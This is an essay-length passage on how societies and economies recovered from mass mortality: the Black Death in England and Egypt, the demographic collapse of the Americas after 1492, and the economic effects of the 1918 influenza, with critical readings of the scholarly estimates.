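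Jedwab and colleagues estimate that a badly hit city with none of these advantages would have stayed small permanently. A harbour or road junction was still valuable after most of the people who used it had died, and it gave migrants a reason to come. A city's recovery can be poor evidence of recovery in the whole society, because the migrants who repopulated Venice reduced the population of the places they left.

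### Labour laws, serfdom and the state

Landowners resisted higher wages. Edward III's government issued an ordinance in 1349 to hold pay at its old level, and Parliament reinforced it with the Statute of Labourers in 1351. France passed a similar law that same year. The English law kept wages down through the 1350s but became less effective after that. Landlords as a group would have gained by refusing to pay more than the legal rate, but a landlord with unharvested corn gained by quietly paying more. The fines for breaking a contract were also small compared with what workers could earn by moving. Borsch (2004) describes the new economy as putting financial pressure on English landlords rather than their peasants.

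Serfdom declined for much the same reason. About half of the English were serfs in 1300, bound to a lord's land and owing him labour or fees. Their number fell from 2 million to about 1 million by 1400, and to a few thousand by 1500. Lords rarely freed them. Serfs left for manors or towns that offered better terms, where employers were too short of labour to send them back.

Scarce labour does not always free workers, however, because it also makes each worker more valuable to whoever can hold on to them. In eastern Europe, where there were few towns to run to and rulers depended on the nobility for soldiers, lords imposed or tightened serfdom after 1500. The economists Alexander Wolitzky and Daron Acemoglu explain the difference by arguing that scarcity gives lords more reason to use force but also gives workers more chance of escaping it, and that which effect is stronger depends on the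 institutions already in place. The change involved bloodshed even in the west, where French peasants revolted in 1358 and English peasants in 1381, both partly over taxes.

No major western European state fell because of the plague. England and France stopped fighting for a few years and resumed serious campaigns in 1355. French kings began to collect regular direct taxes in the following decades, and the government of Ragusa, now Dubrovnik, imposed an early quarantine in 1377. The number of sovereign states in Europe fell from at least 154 in 1300 to 127 in 1500, but this was because states consolidated into larger ones, not because governments broke down. Jedwab and colleagues' survey finds more consolidation in areas with higher mortality, though the relation is weak before 1500 and war may explain some of it.

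A state could evidently lose 40% or more of its people and go on taxing, legislating and fighting, partly because medieval governments did rather little. Most people got their food from their own village and could keep ploughing even if a royal office closed for a season.

### Egypt's canals

Plague reached Egypt in 1347. The fifteenth-century chronicler al-Maqrizi wrote that a ship full of corpses drifted into Alexandria that year, and that in the Nile Delta "no one was left to gather the crops". Egypt was then the centre of the Mamluk Sultanate, a state run by an elite of soldiers recruited as slaves. The historian Stuart Borsch compared Egypt with England because both had farming economies of roughly equal size before the plague. English wages rose afterwards, while real wages in Cairo fell between about 1350 and 1450.

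Borsch (2014), in *Plague Depopulation and Irrigation Decay in Medieval Egypt*, attributes the difference to how the two countries watered their crops. English farmers relied on rain, but Egypt gets almost none, so its farmers relied on the Nile's flood each autumn. Canals carried the water into large basins enclosed by earth dikes, where it soaked the soil for about 45 days before farmers drained it and sowed. Each village maintained its own ditches, while provincial officials ran a larger network, called the sultani system, that connected the villages to one another and to the river.

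Every year the flood left up to a metre and a half of silt in this network's canals, and workers had to rebuild the dikes where they had cut them to let water through. Fifteenth-century writers estimated that the sultani system alone needed 120,000 men each spring. The figure is credible because nineteenth-century engineers counted between about 91,000 and 165,000 men working for 100 to 150 days on similar tasks.

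An irrigation network like Egypt's needs nearly as much maintenance for a small population as for a large one. An English village that lost 40% of its people could give up its worst fields and farm the rest. In an Egyptian province that lost 40%, the canals were just as long and silted up just as fast, so each survivor had to do two-thirds more work to keep them open. When that work was left undone, a blocked canal cut off water to every village beyond it, and a burst dike could flood the next basin and break the next dike, along chains of up to eight basins.

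By the early fifteenth century the official al-Qalqashandi complained that floods of 19 or 20 cubits on the Nile gauge, which had once been dangerously high, no longer watered the fields properly. In 1432 the same flood submerged some districts and left others dry. Borsch thinks the irrigation system could seem stable for decades and then fail suddenly across a whole region, with repairs costing more after each failure. He estimates that farm output had fallen to half its 1315 level by 1400, and to 42% of that level by 1517.

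### Testing the Egyptian argument

The argument depends on heavy and repeated losses in the countryside, where the evidence is thin. Officials in Cairo counted bodies brought to prayer sites before burial, but there are only scattered figures for other places. Borsch filled the gaps by assuming that outbreaks elsewhere rose and fell as they did in Cairo. For the Delta town of Minuf in 1407, he used a reported peak of 140 deaths a day to predict a total of 4,652, close to the reported total of 4,400. But Minuf was a town, and villages may have fared better or worse. Another historian estimated that rural Egypt lost more than 40% of its population between 1347 and 1517, which Borsch considers realistic. The plague returned some 28 times in that period, or about once every six years.

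We can extend the worked example to check whether his figures are consistent. If the number of workers again falls from 100 to 60 and the irrigated land also shrinks by 40%, each survivor has as much land as before and income per person doesn't change. Ruined irrigation therefore makes people poorer only if land goes out of use faster than its farmers die. A survey of 1528 suggests that the irrigation system in the province of Buhayra had lost more than 60% of its capacity. If 60% of the land in the example is lost, total output falls to 52 units and income per person falls by 13%.

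That is still well above Borsch's figure of 42% for 1517. With half the workers gone, the same calculation gives 46 units, close to his estimates, and income per person falls by only 7%. His figures are therefore reasonably consistent if the rural population fell by about half. But if it fell by more than 58%, output per person would have been higher in 1517 than in 1315. The argument is more secure on total output than on how much poorer the average farmer became.

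Borsch's output figure for 1400 may understate production because he worked it out from treasury receipts, and a government that is losing control of the countryside collects less tax even if harvests hold up. Better evidence comes from Buhayra, where the villages that produced little or nothing lay at the far ends of the main canals. Failing canals would explain that pattern, but there is no obvious reason why depopulation alone, or lax tax collection, would affect those villages in particular.

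A shortage of workers is harder to accept as the main cause. Egypt's rural population was in the millions, so even losing half of it would have left enough men for a workforce of 120,000, but somebody had to organise and feed them. Borsch's earlier book, *The Black Death in Egypt and England*, gives most weight to landholding. Mamluk officers lived in the city and drew their income from estates that they did not own and could not leave to their children. When revenue fell, they raised rents, forced peasants to work without pay and took money meant for the canals. An English lord usually lived on his estate, would pass it on to his heirs, and could see what happened if he drove tenants away.

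The two explanations work best together. Plague left each survivor with more of the irrigation system to maintain, and the landholding system gave the people in charge little reason to maintain it. The Low Countries offer a rough comparison, since much of their farmland also relied on dikes and drains that needed upkeep, and they became one of the richest parts of Europe. They lost fewer people, which would help to account for their wealth under either explanation, but local landholders there also managed much of the water themselves. No one has yet compared Egypt with other irrigated regions that plague struck, such as Iraq, though this is the obvious next test and Borsch himself recommends it.

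Egypt came closer to collapse than England did. The Mamluks ruled until the Ottomans conquered the country in 1517, and Egyptians went on farming, but Egypt lost much of its irrigation system, and its farm output in 1597 was still only 45% of its 1315 level.

### Hirshleifer and the lessons for nuclear war

Economists have used the Black Death as a guide to future disasters since at least the 1960s. One of them, Jack Hirshleifer, worked for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with close ties to the military, and wanted to know whether a country could rebuild after a nuclear war. He began with a study of historical disasters for the US Air Force, published in 1963. *Disaster and Recovery* (Hirshleifer, 1966) then examined the Black Death's social, political and economic effects on western Europe in the first decade, and its possible effects over the following century.

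In *Economic Recovery*, Hirshleifer (1965) expected a period of hardship after a nuclear attack but argued that history did not justify pessimism about the eventual outcome. He also rejected the idea that survivors would turn on one another, writing that the "regression to savagery" found in fiction "can draw no support from the historical record" (quoted in Essential Scholars, 2023). He based his reasoning partly on the limits of the evidence, warning in his 1966 study that chroniclers tend to record "the extreme and unusual as opposed to the typical" (quoted in DBx, 2021, *Quotation of the Day*). The warning applies well to al-Maqrizi's claim that famine and plague had killed two-thirds of Egypt's people around 1412.

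The evidence from western Europe mostly supports his view of social order. Courts, taxes and property outlasted the plague, although the murder of whole Jewish communities was savagery, and organised towns, rather than desperate individuals, carried out much of it. The record on economic recovery is less reassuring than he suggested. His study covered western Europe, where farming depended on rain, and he would have reached a different conclusion had he studied Egypt.

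A nuclear war also differs from plague in what it destroys. Germany and Japan were again considerable economic powers within ten years of their defeat in 1945 (Hirshleifer's later article, also called *Disaster and Recovery*), but they had lost buildings and machines and kept most of their skilled people. Medieval Europe lost people and kept its buildings and tools. Neither medieval Europe nor these two countries had to recover from losing a large share of the specialists on whom everyone else depended. In a study reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War*, the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment judged that a few million survivors could sustain a reasonably modern economy in favourable conditions, but expected them to lack some key industrial and technical skills because country people would be more likely to survive than city people.

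The gain in income that followed the Black Death is even less likely to carry over. In the worked example, land receives a third of output. If land and natural resources received only 5% in an industrial economy, losing 40% of the workers would raise output per person by 2.6%, even if everything else worked as before. A small loss from disrupted trade and specialisation would cancel that gain. Survivors would also inherit more machinery per person, but the extra machines would add little to output if the people who knew how to run them, or who supplied their fuel and parts, were dead.

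Egypt's canals resemble a power grid more than England's fields do, because canals and grids need much the same upkeep however many people use them, and a single break can cut off distant places. English peasants could leave a bad field for a better one, but city dwellers who lost water and electricity would have to repair the network or move somewhere that still had them. After a pandemic that struck everywhere, there might be few such places.

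## Epidemics and conquest in the Americas after 1492

In the Americas after 1492, epidemics arrived together with foreign conquest. By the mid-1530s, Spanish forces had overthrown the two largest states there, the Aztec and Inca empires, whereas plague had left England's kings and Egypt's sultans in power. Koch, Brierley and colleagues (2019), in *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying*, estimate that the population of the Americas fell by 90%, from 60.5 million in 1492 to about 6 million in 1600. Newson (1993), in *The Demographic Collapse of Native Peoples of the Americas, 1492-1650*, knows of no parallel to this decline in world history.

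The Americas after 1492 are the main historical case in which mass death coincided with the end of political orders, but it is hard to say how much one caused the other. The conquerors also took the survivors' land and labour, and moved into the emptied regions, bringing enslaved Africans with them. A region's population could therefore return to its earlier size even if the peoples who had lived there did not recover.

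### How many people lived in the Americas

No census of the Americas survives from before contact, and colonial officials began counting only after the first epidemics, so researchers must estimate the earlier population from indirect evidence. One common source is tribute, the goods that towns owed to their rulers, but different plausible assumptions can produce very different estimates. Suppose a town delivered 2,000 cotton cloaks a year. If each household owed one cloak and had 4.5 members, and a tenth of the people were exempt, the town had 10,000 inhabitants. If each household owed two cloaks and had four members, and nobody was exempt, it had 4,000.

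Another method is to multiply the population at its lowest point by an assumed ratio of the original population to that low. The anthropologist Henry Dobyns multiplied about 4.5 million people by 20 to 25, which gave him an original population of 90 to 112.5 million. Archaeologists can also count houses or measure settled areas, but they have to guess how many of the houses were occupied at the same time and whether unexcavated areas were as densely populated.

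Such choices explain most of the disagreement. Twentieth-century estimates of the hemisphere's native population run from 8.4 million to Dobyns's 112.5 million. For the Caribbean island of Hispaniola, scholars using the same friar's report have reached figures from 60,000 to 8 million. Newson adds that low estimates often came from researchers who played down epidemics and dismissed early accounts as exaggerated. Ideas about how "advanced" native societies were could also influence the result, she notes. She thinks the low estimates are now untenable, though few scholars accept the highest ones.

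Koch and colleagues combined 119 published population estimates for seven regions in every possible way and took the median of the resulting totals. Half of the totals lie between 44.8 and 78.2 million. Every study got equal weight regardless of quality, so this range shows how much scholars disagree, not how likely it is to contain the true figure. If many of the studies make the same mistake about tribute, the median reflects that mistake too.

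The estimated percentage lost varies less than the estimated starting population. If 6 million people were alive in 1600, a starting population of 40 million implies a loss of 85%, and Dobyns's figures imply about 94%. Only a very low starting figure, such as 8.4 million, implies a much smaller loss (29%). Koch and colleagues treat the whole difference of 54.5 million as deaths in the disaster, which is too simple because people were being born and dying throughout the century. Jones (2003) points out in *Virgin Soils Revisited* that a population declining by only 2.3% a year shrinks by 90% in a hundred years, and low birth rates could account for part of that decline.

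Pollen gives some independent support for a large population decline. Koch and colleagues describe 14 sites in Latin America where pollen shows human activity in this period. Researchers attribute changes in vegetation at seven of them to depopulation after contact, while farming increased at four and people had left the other three before 1492. This evidence is clearer than any pollen evidence from Justinian's time, although 14 sites are few for two continents. Koch and colleagues also calculate that wild vegetation grew back over 56 million hectares of farmland, an area about the size of France, and removed enough carbon dioxide from the air to help cool the planet. But they derived the area from their population estimate, so it can't confirm that estimate.

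### Smallpox and the fall of the Aztec state

In 1519 the strongest power in central Mexico was an alliance of three cities, now known as the Aztec Empire. Its leading people, the Mexica, lived in Tenochtitlan, on the site of present-day Mexico City. They took tribute from hundreds of subject towns, each a small political unit, or *altepetl*, with its own institutions.

Hernán Cortés landed on the Mexican coast in 1519 and entered Tenochtitlan, but the Mexica drove his men out on 30 June 1520. By then a second Spanish expedition had accidentally brought smallpox to the coast near Veracruz. The epidemic reached the capital in September or October and lasted about sixty days. It killed Cuitlahuac, the ruler who had expelled the Spaniards, after he had been in power for only eighty days. Cortés returned to the area around the capital in January 1521, won over or defeated the subject towns one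 at a time, and took Tenochtitlan later that year with the help of tens of thousands of native troops.

McCaa (1994), in *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe*, believes that the 1520 smallpox epidemic in Mexico killed between a tenth and a half of the population, probably near the middle of that range, but he doesn't think anyone can establish the exact share. He was responding to the historian Francis Brooks, who argued that the epidemic was mild, much like smallpox in Europe, and that later writers had copied a Franciscan friar's exaggerations. McCaa checked the Spanish and native sources and found that several native annals list smallpox as the main event of 1520. The friar, Toribio de Motolinía, had written that half the people died in "some provinces", which a careless abridgement changed to more than half in most provinces. In Spain nearly everyone caught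 smallpox as a child, so few adults fell ill during outbreaks, whereas in Mexico people of every age did. If a third of Mexicans were children, this difference alone would have made the death rate three times as high as in Europe.

The epidemic made a succession crisis much worse while a rival army was ready to exploit it. New Mexica rulers usually secured the loyalty of subject towns through military campaigns, and Cuitlahuac's young successor had no time for one before Cortés returned. The loss of about 30% of the population does not by itself explain the fall of the state. England lost more in the Black Death, and its government was at war again within a few years. Smallpox also killed many people in Tlaxcala, Cortés's chief native ally.

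If McCaa's estimate is about right, roughly two-thirds of the population was still alive when the Aztec state fell. The 90% decline therefore cannot have caused the state's fall, because most of the decline came later, under Spanish rule.

### The epidemics of 1545 and 1576

The two later epidemics probably killed a larger share of the population. Mexicans called the disease *cocoliztli*, a Nahuatl word for pestilence. In *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico*, Acuna-Soto, Stahle and colleagues (2002) report that it killed 5 to 15 million people, up to 80% of the native population, between 1545 and 1548, and another 2 to 2.5 million, about half of those left, between 1576 and 1578.

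These figures do not fit together well. The estimates behind the paper's own graph start from 11 million people in 1519, too few for 15 million deaths in 1545. The toll for 1576 implies that 4 to 5 million people were alive just before the epidemic, but a census in 1568 had found only 2.7 million in central Mexico. The percentages are more useful than the totals but are still rough. Witnesses disagreed about which epidemic was the worst, partly because a smaller share of a large population can be a greater number of people. Diego Muñoz Camargo, a historian from Tlaxcala, thought that the epidemic of 1520 must have killed the most because the population was larger then.

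The cause of cocoliztli is uncertain. Acuna-Soto and colleagues argue that it was a haemorrhagic fever native to Mexico and carried by rodents. Victims bled from the nose, eyes and mouth, often dying within three or four days, and the disease largely spared the hot coasts, where an infection brought by ship should also have spread. Tree rings show that both epidemics came during the worst drought in six centuries, and the 1545 epidemic began during a brief wet spell, when rodents may have multiplied. However, a later team found DNA of the bacterium *Salmonella enterica* in teeth from a cemetery linked to the first epidemic, according to *The past, present and future of ancient bacterial DNA*. Finding a pathogen in some of the dead does not prove that it caused the whole epidemic, and *Ancient viral genomes reveal introduction of human pathogenic viruses into Mexico* still describes the cause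 as unknown.

### When Mexico regained its population

The successive figures for central Mexico show a long decline.

| Date | Population | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1519 | 4.5 to 30 million | Modern estimates |
| 1568 | 2.7 million | First comprehensive census |
| 1605 | Up to 1.37 million native people | Estimate by Sherburne Cook and Woodrow Borah |
| About 1650 | 1.5 million | Dobyns's estimate of the low point |

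The last two figures come from different researchers, so they are not evidence of growth between 1605 and 1650. Newson dates the first signs of recovery to the 1620s and 1630s. The native population of three large bishoprics rose by 20% in the second half of the 17th century, or less than 0.4% a year. At that rate, recovering from a twentyfold loss would have taken about 820 years.

Population growth sped up later. Country Studies, a set of reference handbooks, puts Mexico's population at about 20 million at the conquest, barely 1 million in 1600 and 15 million in 1910, and dates its return to its 1519 level to 1940. By this estimate, recovery took 421 years, compared with about 250 for Europe after the Black Death.

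The date of Mexico's recovery depends heavily on the estimate of its population in 1519. Mexico had about 6.8 million people in 1803 and 10.4 million in 1884. If it had 4.5 million in 1519, it recovered before 1803, and if it had 10 million, it recovered by the 1880s. These comparisons are loose because many early estimates cover only central Mexico, while the later counts cover the whole country. However, scholars who accept a starting population of 20 million or more have little doubt that recovery took until the twentieth century.

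### Hispaniola and the Tenetehara

On Hispaniola, now divided between Haiti and the Dominican Republic, native society disappeared within about two generations of Columbus's arrival. A count in 1508 recorded 60,000 native people. Even if only 300,000 had lived there in 1492, one of the lower estimates, the population had fallen by 80% in sixteen years. Jones cites a figure of 125 for 1570.

Smallpox reached the island in December 1518 and killed a third of the remaining native people, according to Indigenous Mexico's *Smallpox Comes to the Americas (1507-1524)*. Most of the population decline had happened by then. Earlier diseases contributed, since Koch and colleagues date the first outbreak to 1497, but the Spaniards were also forcing islanders to work, and within a decade they were raiding nearby islands for replacements. The Spanish crown did not ban the enslavement of native people until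 1542, too late to help most of those in the Caribbean.

Some much smaller societies survived by changing their customs. Newson describes how the anthropologist Charles Wagley compared two Tupi peoples of Brazil. The Tapirapé kept marriage rules and other customs that had once limited their population, and they dwindled after contact with Europeans. The Tenetehara survived, and their more flexible rules made it easier for survivors to remarry and have children. In a village of a hundred people, an epidemic can leave a young widow with no surviving man whom custom allows her to marry, so a strict rule can prevent recovery even after the disease has gone. The two peoples may have differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

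### Lack of immunity or colonial rule

The best-known explanation for the deaths is that native Americans had no immunity. In 1976 the historian Alfred Crosby described "virgin soil" epidemics as those that strike people with no previous contact with a disease, who are "therefore immunologically almost defenseless". Jones agrees that native Americans died in enormous numbers, largely from diseases new to them, but he objects that "no immunity" can mean at least three things. People may lack protective genes, they may lack the antibodies that others acquire by catching the disease in childhood, or their immune systems may have been weakened by hunger, exhaustion and stress. In the third case, colonists bear much of the responsibility.

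The evidence that native Americans were genetically more vulnerable to these diseases is poor. When measles first reached isolated Yanomami villages in Venezuela and Brazil in 1968, many people died, but the geneticist James Neel found no sign of an inborn susceptibility. The virologist Francis Black theorized instead that native Americans were unusually similar to one another genetically, so a virus that had adapted to one person was already partly adapted to the next. Koch and colleagues report no evidence that genetic differences made the epidemics so severe.

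A lack of childhood exposure matters more, partly because everyone falls ill at once. Motolinía wrote that the sick in 1520 could not nurse one another and that there was nobody to make bread. McCaa describes a later smallpox outbreak, among the Hopi of Arizona in 1898 and 1899, in which 24 of the 421 infected people who accepted nursing died, or 6%. In a settlement about half that size that refused nursing, 163 people died, or 74%. The two groups chose for themselves and may have differed in other ways, but genes are unlikely to explain a twelvefold gap in death rates between people from the same nation. In this case lack of immunity and social breakdown are parts of one explanation, because when everyone is sick, nobody can bring water and food.

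Losses varied widely among peoples who were all new to these diseases, so immunity cannot explain the differences. Newson cites estimates that by 1571 the population had fallen about 70% in the central Andean highlands and about 98% on the nearby coast. Coastal Mexico also lost more than the plateau. Malaria may have killed people in the hot lowlands, but Newson thinks it spread too slowly to explain the early losses, and the first definite yellow fever epidemic came only in the 1640s. Colonists had also taken over much lowland to grow sugar and cacao. On the coast of Peru, irrigation works decayed because there were too few workers and officials to maintain them, much as had happened in Egypt.

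Cocoliztli is also a problem for the virgin soil account. If it was a native fever, the population's long isolation from Europe played no part in Mexico's deadliest epidemic, and drought mattered more, as did the treatment of people whom Acuna-Soto and colleagues describe as virtual slaves, overworked and badly fed. They worked under the *encomienda*, which granted a colonist the right to tribute and labour from particular communities.

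War looks like a minor cause of the population decline. The Tlaxcalans fought on the winning side, and their numbers still fell catastrophically. Smallpox also reached the Andes before the Spanish army did, so an epidemic could spread without colonial rule.

A rough calculation helps to compare the two explanations. If the epidemics of 1520, 1545 and 1576 killed 30%, 80% and 50% of Mexicans, and the population grew by 0.5% a year between them, about 9 of every 100 people in 1519 would be left in 1578. These three epidemics alone could then explain almost the whole decline. But 80% is the top of the range for 1545. If that epidemic killed 50%, 23 people would be left, or 17 or 18 without the growth between epidemics. In either case, a 90% decline requires other causes, such as smaller epidemics and an excess of ordinary deaths over births.

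Colonial rule probably reduced births. In Huánuco, Peru, average family size is thought to have fallen from about six before contact to 2.5 in 1560. From the 1570s, Spain's forced labour system sent some 13,500 workers a year to the silver mines of Potosí, in what is now Bolivia, from communities across a region 800 miles long. Newson argues that long absences and flight from the draft harmed the population more than the mine work itself, because they broke up families. She contrasts this with Ecuador, where textile workshops were harsh but were located inside native communities, which survived better.

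Native numbers began to grow again in Mexico in the 1620s or 1630s, but not in Peru until the second half of the eighteenth century. Lack of earlier exposure cannot easily explain this gap, because both populations were large and had met many of the same diseases by 1600. That lack matters more for small, scattered peoples. Measles needs roughly 200,000 to 500,000 people to circulate continuously, so in a small group it dies out, a generation grows up unexposed, and the next outbreak again kills adults as well as children. Colonial rule seems to explain the slow and uneven recovery better than lack of acquired immunity does, though the latter seems the better explanation for the first great waves of death.

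### The recovery of places and of peoples

More than 20 million people live on Hispaniola today, more than twice the highest estimate for 1492. European settlers and enslaved Africans repopulated the island, but the society that Columbus found there has not recovered.

Mexico is a less clear case because its 1940 total includes everyone in the country, many of whom had both native and European or African ancestors. Newson considers intermarriage a small factor in the native decline of the sixteenth century but a growing one later. Children of mixed parentage added to Mexico's population but were not necessarily counted as native, so the native population could seem to shrink while the number of its descendants grew.

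An economic history entry, *Mexico*, reports that productivity rose between 1519 and 1630 while the native population fell by more than 90%. This resembles the gains in western Europe after the Black Death, but much of the benefit could go to whoever controlled the land and labour. Average output per person, which includes Spanish landowners, is therefore a poor guide to how native villagers lived.

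The Aztec state never returned, but many of the towns it had ruled survived. In *Pandemic Spikes and Broken Spears*, Diaz-Cayeros, Espinosa-Balbuena and Jha (2022) traced 1,093 settlements from a Spanish survey of 1548. Their average population fell from an estimated 2,377 to 128 by 1646, and 36% had disappeared by 1790. Yet 13% were larger at the end of the colonial period than at the start. These figures may understate the losses, because the survey missed any town that had vanished before 1548. They may also include, among the towns that disappeared, some that Spanish officials had merged with others.

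The towns that did best often made cochineal, a red dye from a domesticated insect. Europeans wanted the dye, and production stayed in native hands because rivals failed to breed the insects abroad and overseers could not easily enforce the skill and care the work needed. Compared with similar towns, cochineal producers were 13 percentage points more likely to exist in 1790, and their populations were 1.7 times as large. Towns that had supplied quetzal feathers, which Aztec nobles prized but few Europeans bought, were more than 86% smaller than similar places by then. Gold and cacao towns lasted longer than others but ended up no larger, since Spaniards could seize the mines and grow cacao elsewhere. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because Diaz-Cayeros and colleagues had records of only 74 cochineal towns and 41 feather towns. However, they found the advantage of cochineal even among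 towns in the same province.

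## The 1918 influenza and Covid-19

The influenza pandemic of 1918 to 1920 and Covid-19 are the best evidence of how industrial economies respond to a pandemic. Plague and smallpox struck societies in which most people farmed. The 1918 influenza was the deadliest pandemic to reach economies that already depended on factories, railways and telephones, and Covid-19 was the next to disrupt almost all of the world's economies at once. Influenza killed about 2% of the world's people, and Covid-19 killed about 0.2% in its first two years, both far smaller shares than died in the Black Death or the epidemics in Mexico. In Western Samoa, a small farming society, influenza killed about a fifth of the people within two months in 1918.

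### Deaths and output in 1918

For *The Coronavirus and the Great Influenza Pandemic* (2020), Barro, Ursúa and Weng compiled influenza death rates for 48 countries that held 92% of the world's population. They used annual records of deaths from influenza and pneumonia where these existed. For some other countries, they counted how far deaths between 1918 and 1920 exceeded the average for the three years before and after. They put the world total at about 40 million deaths, or 2.1% of the population, though others estimate at least 50 million.

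Industrial countries lost a much smaller share of their people than that. India lost 5.2% of its population and accounted for two-fifths of all deaths, while Britain and the United States each lost about 0.5% and Germany 0.8%. The evidence from 1918 on industrial economies therefore mostly covers losses of 1% or less. However, the disease killed an unusual number of healthy young adults, so it damaged the workforce more than the same number of deaths among elderly people would have.

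The three economists then compared each country's death rates with its economic growth. They used annual growth in output per person in 42 countries from 1901 to 1929, and measured the intensity of the First World War by the share of each population killed in combat. Their simplest equation was:

growth = 2.0% − 2.98 × influenza death rate − 17.9 × combat death rate

By this equation, if a country at peace lost 1% of its people to influenza in one year, its output per person would fall by about 1% instead of growing by 2%. At the world death rate of 2.1%, influenza reduced output per person by about 6%. A similar equation for 30 countries gives a fall of about 8% in consumption per person.

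Both estimates are imprecise. The standard error on the influenza coefficient implies a 95% range of about 1% to 11% for the fall in output. The 6% loss that Barro and colleagues give for a "typical country" applies to a country with the world's overall death rate, which India's deaths pushed up. The average country in their data lost 1.4% of its people, and their equation gives a fall in output of about 4% at that death rate.

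The study also cannot show whether output recovered. If a pandemic lowers growth for a year and growth then returns to normal, the economy stays smaller than it would have been. A full recovery requires a period of faster-than-normal growth. Barro and colleagues found signs of this over the following eight years, but their estimates were too imprecise to distinguish a complete recovery from no recovery at all. For the war, they could conclude that roughly half of the loss was permanent.

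### Separating influenza from the war

The deadliest wave of influenza came in the last months of the First World War, so a fall in output in 1918 or 1919 could have come from the disease, the fighting or the end of war production. Barro and colleagues could separate the effect of influenza from that of the war only because influenza also struck many countries that took no part in the war. In most of the large industrial economies, though, they estimated that the war had a far bigger effect than influenza.

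| Country | Died of influenza | Died in combat | Implied fall in output from influenza | Implied fall in output from war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 5.2% | 0.01% | 16% | 0.1% |
| Italy | 1.2% | 1.2% | 4% | 22% |
| Japan | 1.0% | 0.04% | 3% | 1% |
| Germany | 0.8% | 2.7% | 2% | 47% |
| United States | 0.5% | 0.05% | 1.5% | 1% |
| Britain | 0.5% | 1.4% | 1% | 24% |

An error of one tenth in the figure for the war's effect on Germany would be twice as large as the whole estimated effect of influenza there. Combat deaths are also a crude measure of economic damage, because a naval blockade can ruin trade without killing soldiers. Neutral Denmark had no combat deaths, yet its unemployment began to rise in late 1917, almost a year before influenza arrived. For Russia, the data list combat deaths as zero after 1918, although the civil war continued. Any harm the civil war did to output in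 1919 and 1920 could therefore look like an effect of influenza.

India seems to be the strongest evidence for a large effect of influenza, because the equation predicts a 15.6% fall in output and output actually fell by 14.6% between 1916 and 1918. But the monsoon failed in 1918. Drought would have reduced the harvest even without an epidemic, and hungry people were more likely to die once they fell ill, so the drought could have both raised the death rate and lowered output.

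Comparisons within one country avoid some of these problems, because the whole country was in the same war. In Italy, where the authorities took few effective measures to contain the disease, Carillo and Jappelli found that growth in output per person was about 6.5% lower in the regions with the most deaths than in those with the fewest. The difference disappeared within three years. In Denmark, income per worker fell by about 5% from 1917 to 1918, with larger falls in the worst-hit municipalities, and then recovered quickly. These studies suggest that most of the damage was temporary, at least where about 1% or less of the population died.

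### American business in the autumn of 1918

In the United States, so many people fell ill at once that some services nearly stopped. *Pandemics Depress the Economy, Public Health Interventions Do Not* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2022) collects newspaper reports from autumn 1918. The Bell Telephone Company in Philadelphia had more than 850 operators off sick, over a quarter of its force, and asked customers to call as little as possible. In Oakland, California, 75 of the city's 90 refuse collectors had influenza, and collection stopped. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that production had fallen by about half in some parts of the country.

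Fear of infection also kept customers away, cutting attendance at cinemas in St Paul, Minnesota, by nearly half before the city closed them. In Cincinnati, 32% of pupils were absent on the day of one survey, but only 12% were ill, and parents were keeping the rest at home.

Yet the national economy soon recovered. In *What Happened to the U.S. Economy during the 1918 Influenza Pandemic?*, Velde (2022) examined weekly and monthly records and found that influenza reduced the supply of labour sharply but briefly. He attributes most of the short recession to the end of the war. A 2020 draft of the paper reports that industrial output rebounded within months, shops seemed little affected, and business failures did not increase.

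The series that Barro and colleagues use shows a substantial decline in annual output in 1919, while an estimate cited in VoxEU's *1918 influenza did not kill US economy* shows real output growing by about 1%. Either way, influenza cannot explain most of the 12% fall in output per person between 1918 and 1921. The steepest drop came in 1921, long after deaths had peaked, and the American death rate implies a fall of only about 1.5%.

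Severe disruption in October 1918 led to only a mild recession over the year, mostly because it was short. If a quarter of a firm's workers are off sick for four weeks, it loses about 2% of a year's labour, and it can make up some of that afterwards if its machines are intact and its staff return. It would be in much greater trouble if its workers never came back, or if it could not stop for even a week.

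### Whether early closures helped the economy

American cities responded to the influenza at different speeds, and economists have used these differences to study whether restrictions worsened the economic damage. Most cities closed schools, theatres and churches and banned large gatherings, but few ordered ordinary businesses to shut. Correia and colleagues compared 46 cities by how soon they acted and how long the measures lasted. Cities above the median for both speed and duration had about 50% fewer deaths at the peak of the epidemic, and 24 to 34% fewer overall from September 1918 to February 1919.

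The economists measured short-run disruption using a business magazine's brief weekly reports on trade in 27 cities. They scored a city 0 when a report mentioned disruption and 100 when it did not. Between September and February, the average score fell by 41 points in cities with strict measures and by 52 points in the others. After allowing for other differences between the cities, they estimated that strict measures lowered the score by 5 points, with a 90% range from a 14.7-point reduction to a 4.6-point gain. The data therefore rule out severe additional damage from strict measures, but not modest damage.

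They also claimed, more surprisingly, that the cities with strict measures did better afterwards. Before any adjustments, these cities had 18% more growth in manufacturing employment between 1914 and 1919 than the others. But influenza spread from east to west, so western cities had more warning and usually acted faster, and many of them were already growing rapidly. Seattle and Los Angeles would probably have gained factory jobs even without strict measures.

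Lilley, Lilley and Rinaldi (2020), in *Public Health Interventions and Economic Growth*, argued that population growth between 1910 and 1917 explained the whole link between restrictions and employment. Once they allowed for earlier trends, they found that the effect of the restrictions was "a noisy zero". They could not rule out either a substantial benefit or substantial harm.

The original three economists replied in *Response to Lilley, Lilley, and Rinaldi (2020)* that no one had counted city populations in 1917. The Census Bureau had estimated them by assuming that each city kept growing by the same number of people a year as between 1900 and 1910. For Spokane, Washington, this gave a figure more than 50% above the census counts of both 1910 and 1920. Across all the cities, the average error was 6.7%, about ten times the share of Americans whom influenza killed.

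Their criticism of the 1917 figures is right, but it does not answer the objection. Figures extrapolated from 1900 to 1910 still reflect which cities were booming in that decade, and those cities may have kept attracting industry for other reasons. Correia and colleagues tested this by controlling for each city's population in both 1900 and 1910. Cities with strict measures still did no worse, and perhaps better, though the economists called their evidence "indicative, not conclusive".

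By 2022 they were making a more modest claim. With their standard adjustments, cities that acted early and firmly had about 10% more manufacturing employment in 1919 than other cities, with a 95% range from 1% less to 20% more. There is no manufacturing census between 1914 and 1919, so we can't see directly whether the cities had begun to diverge before the influenza came.

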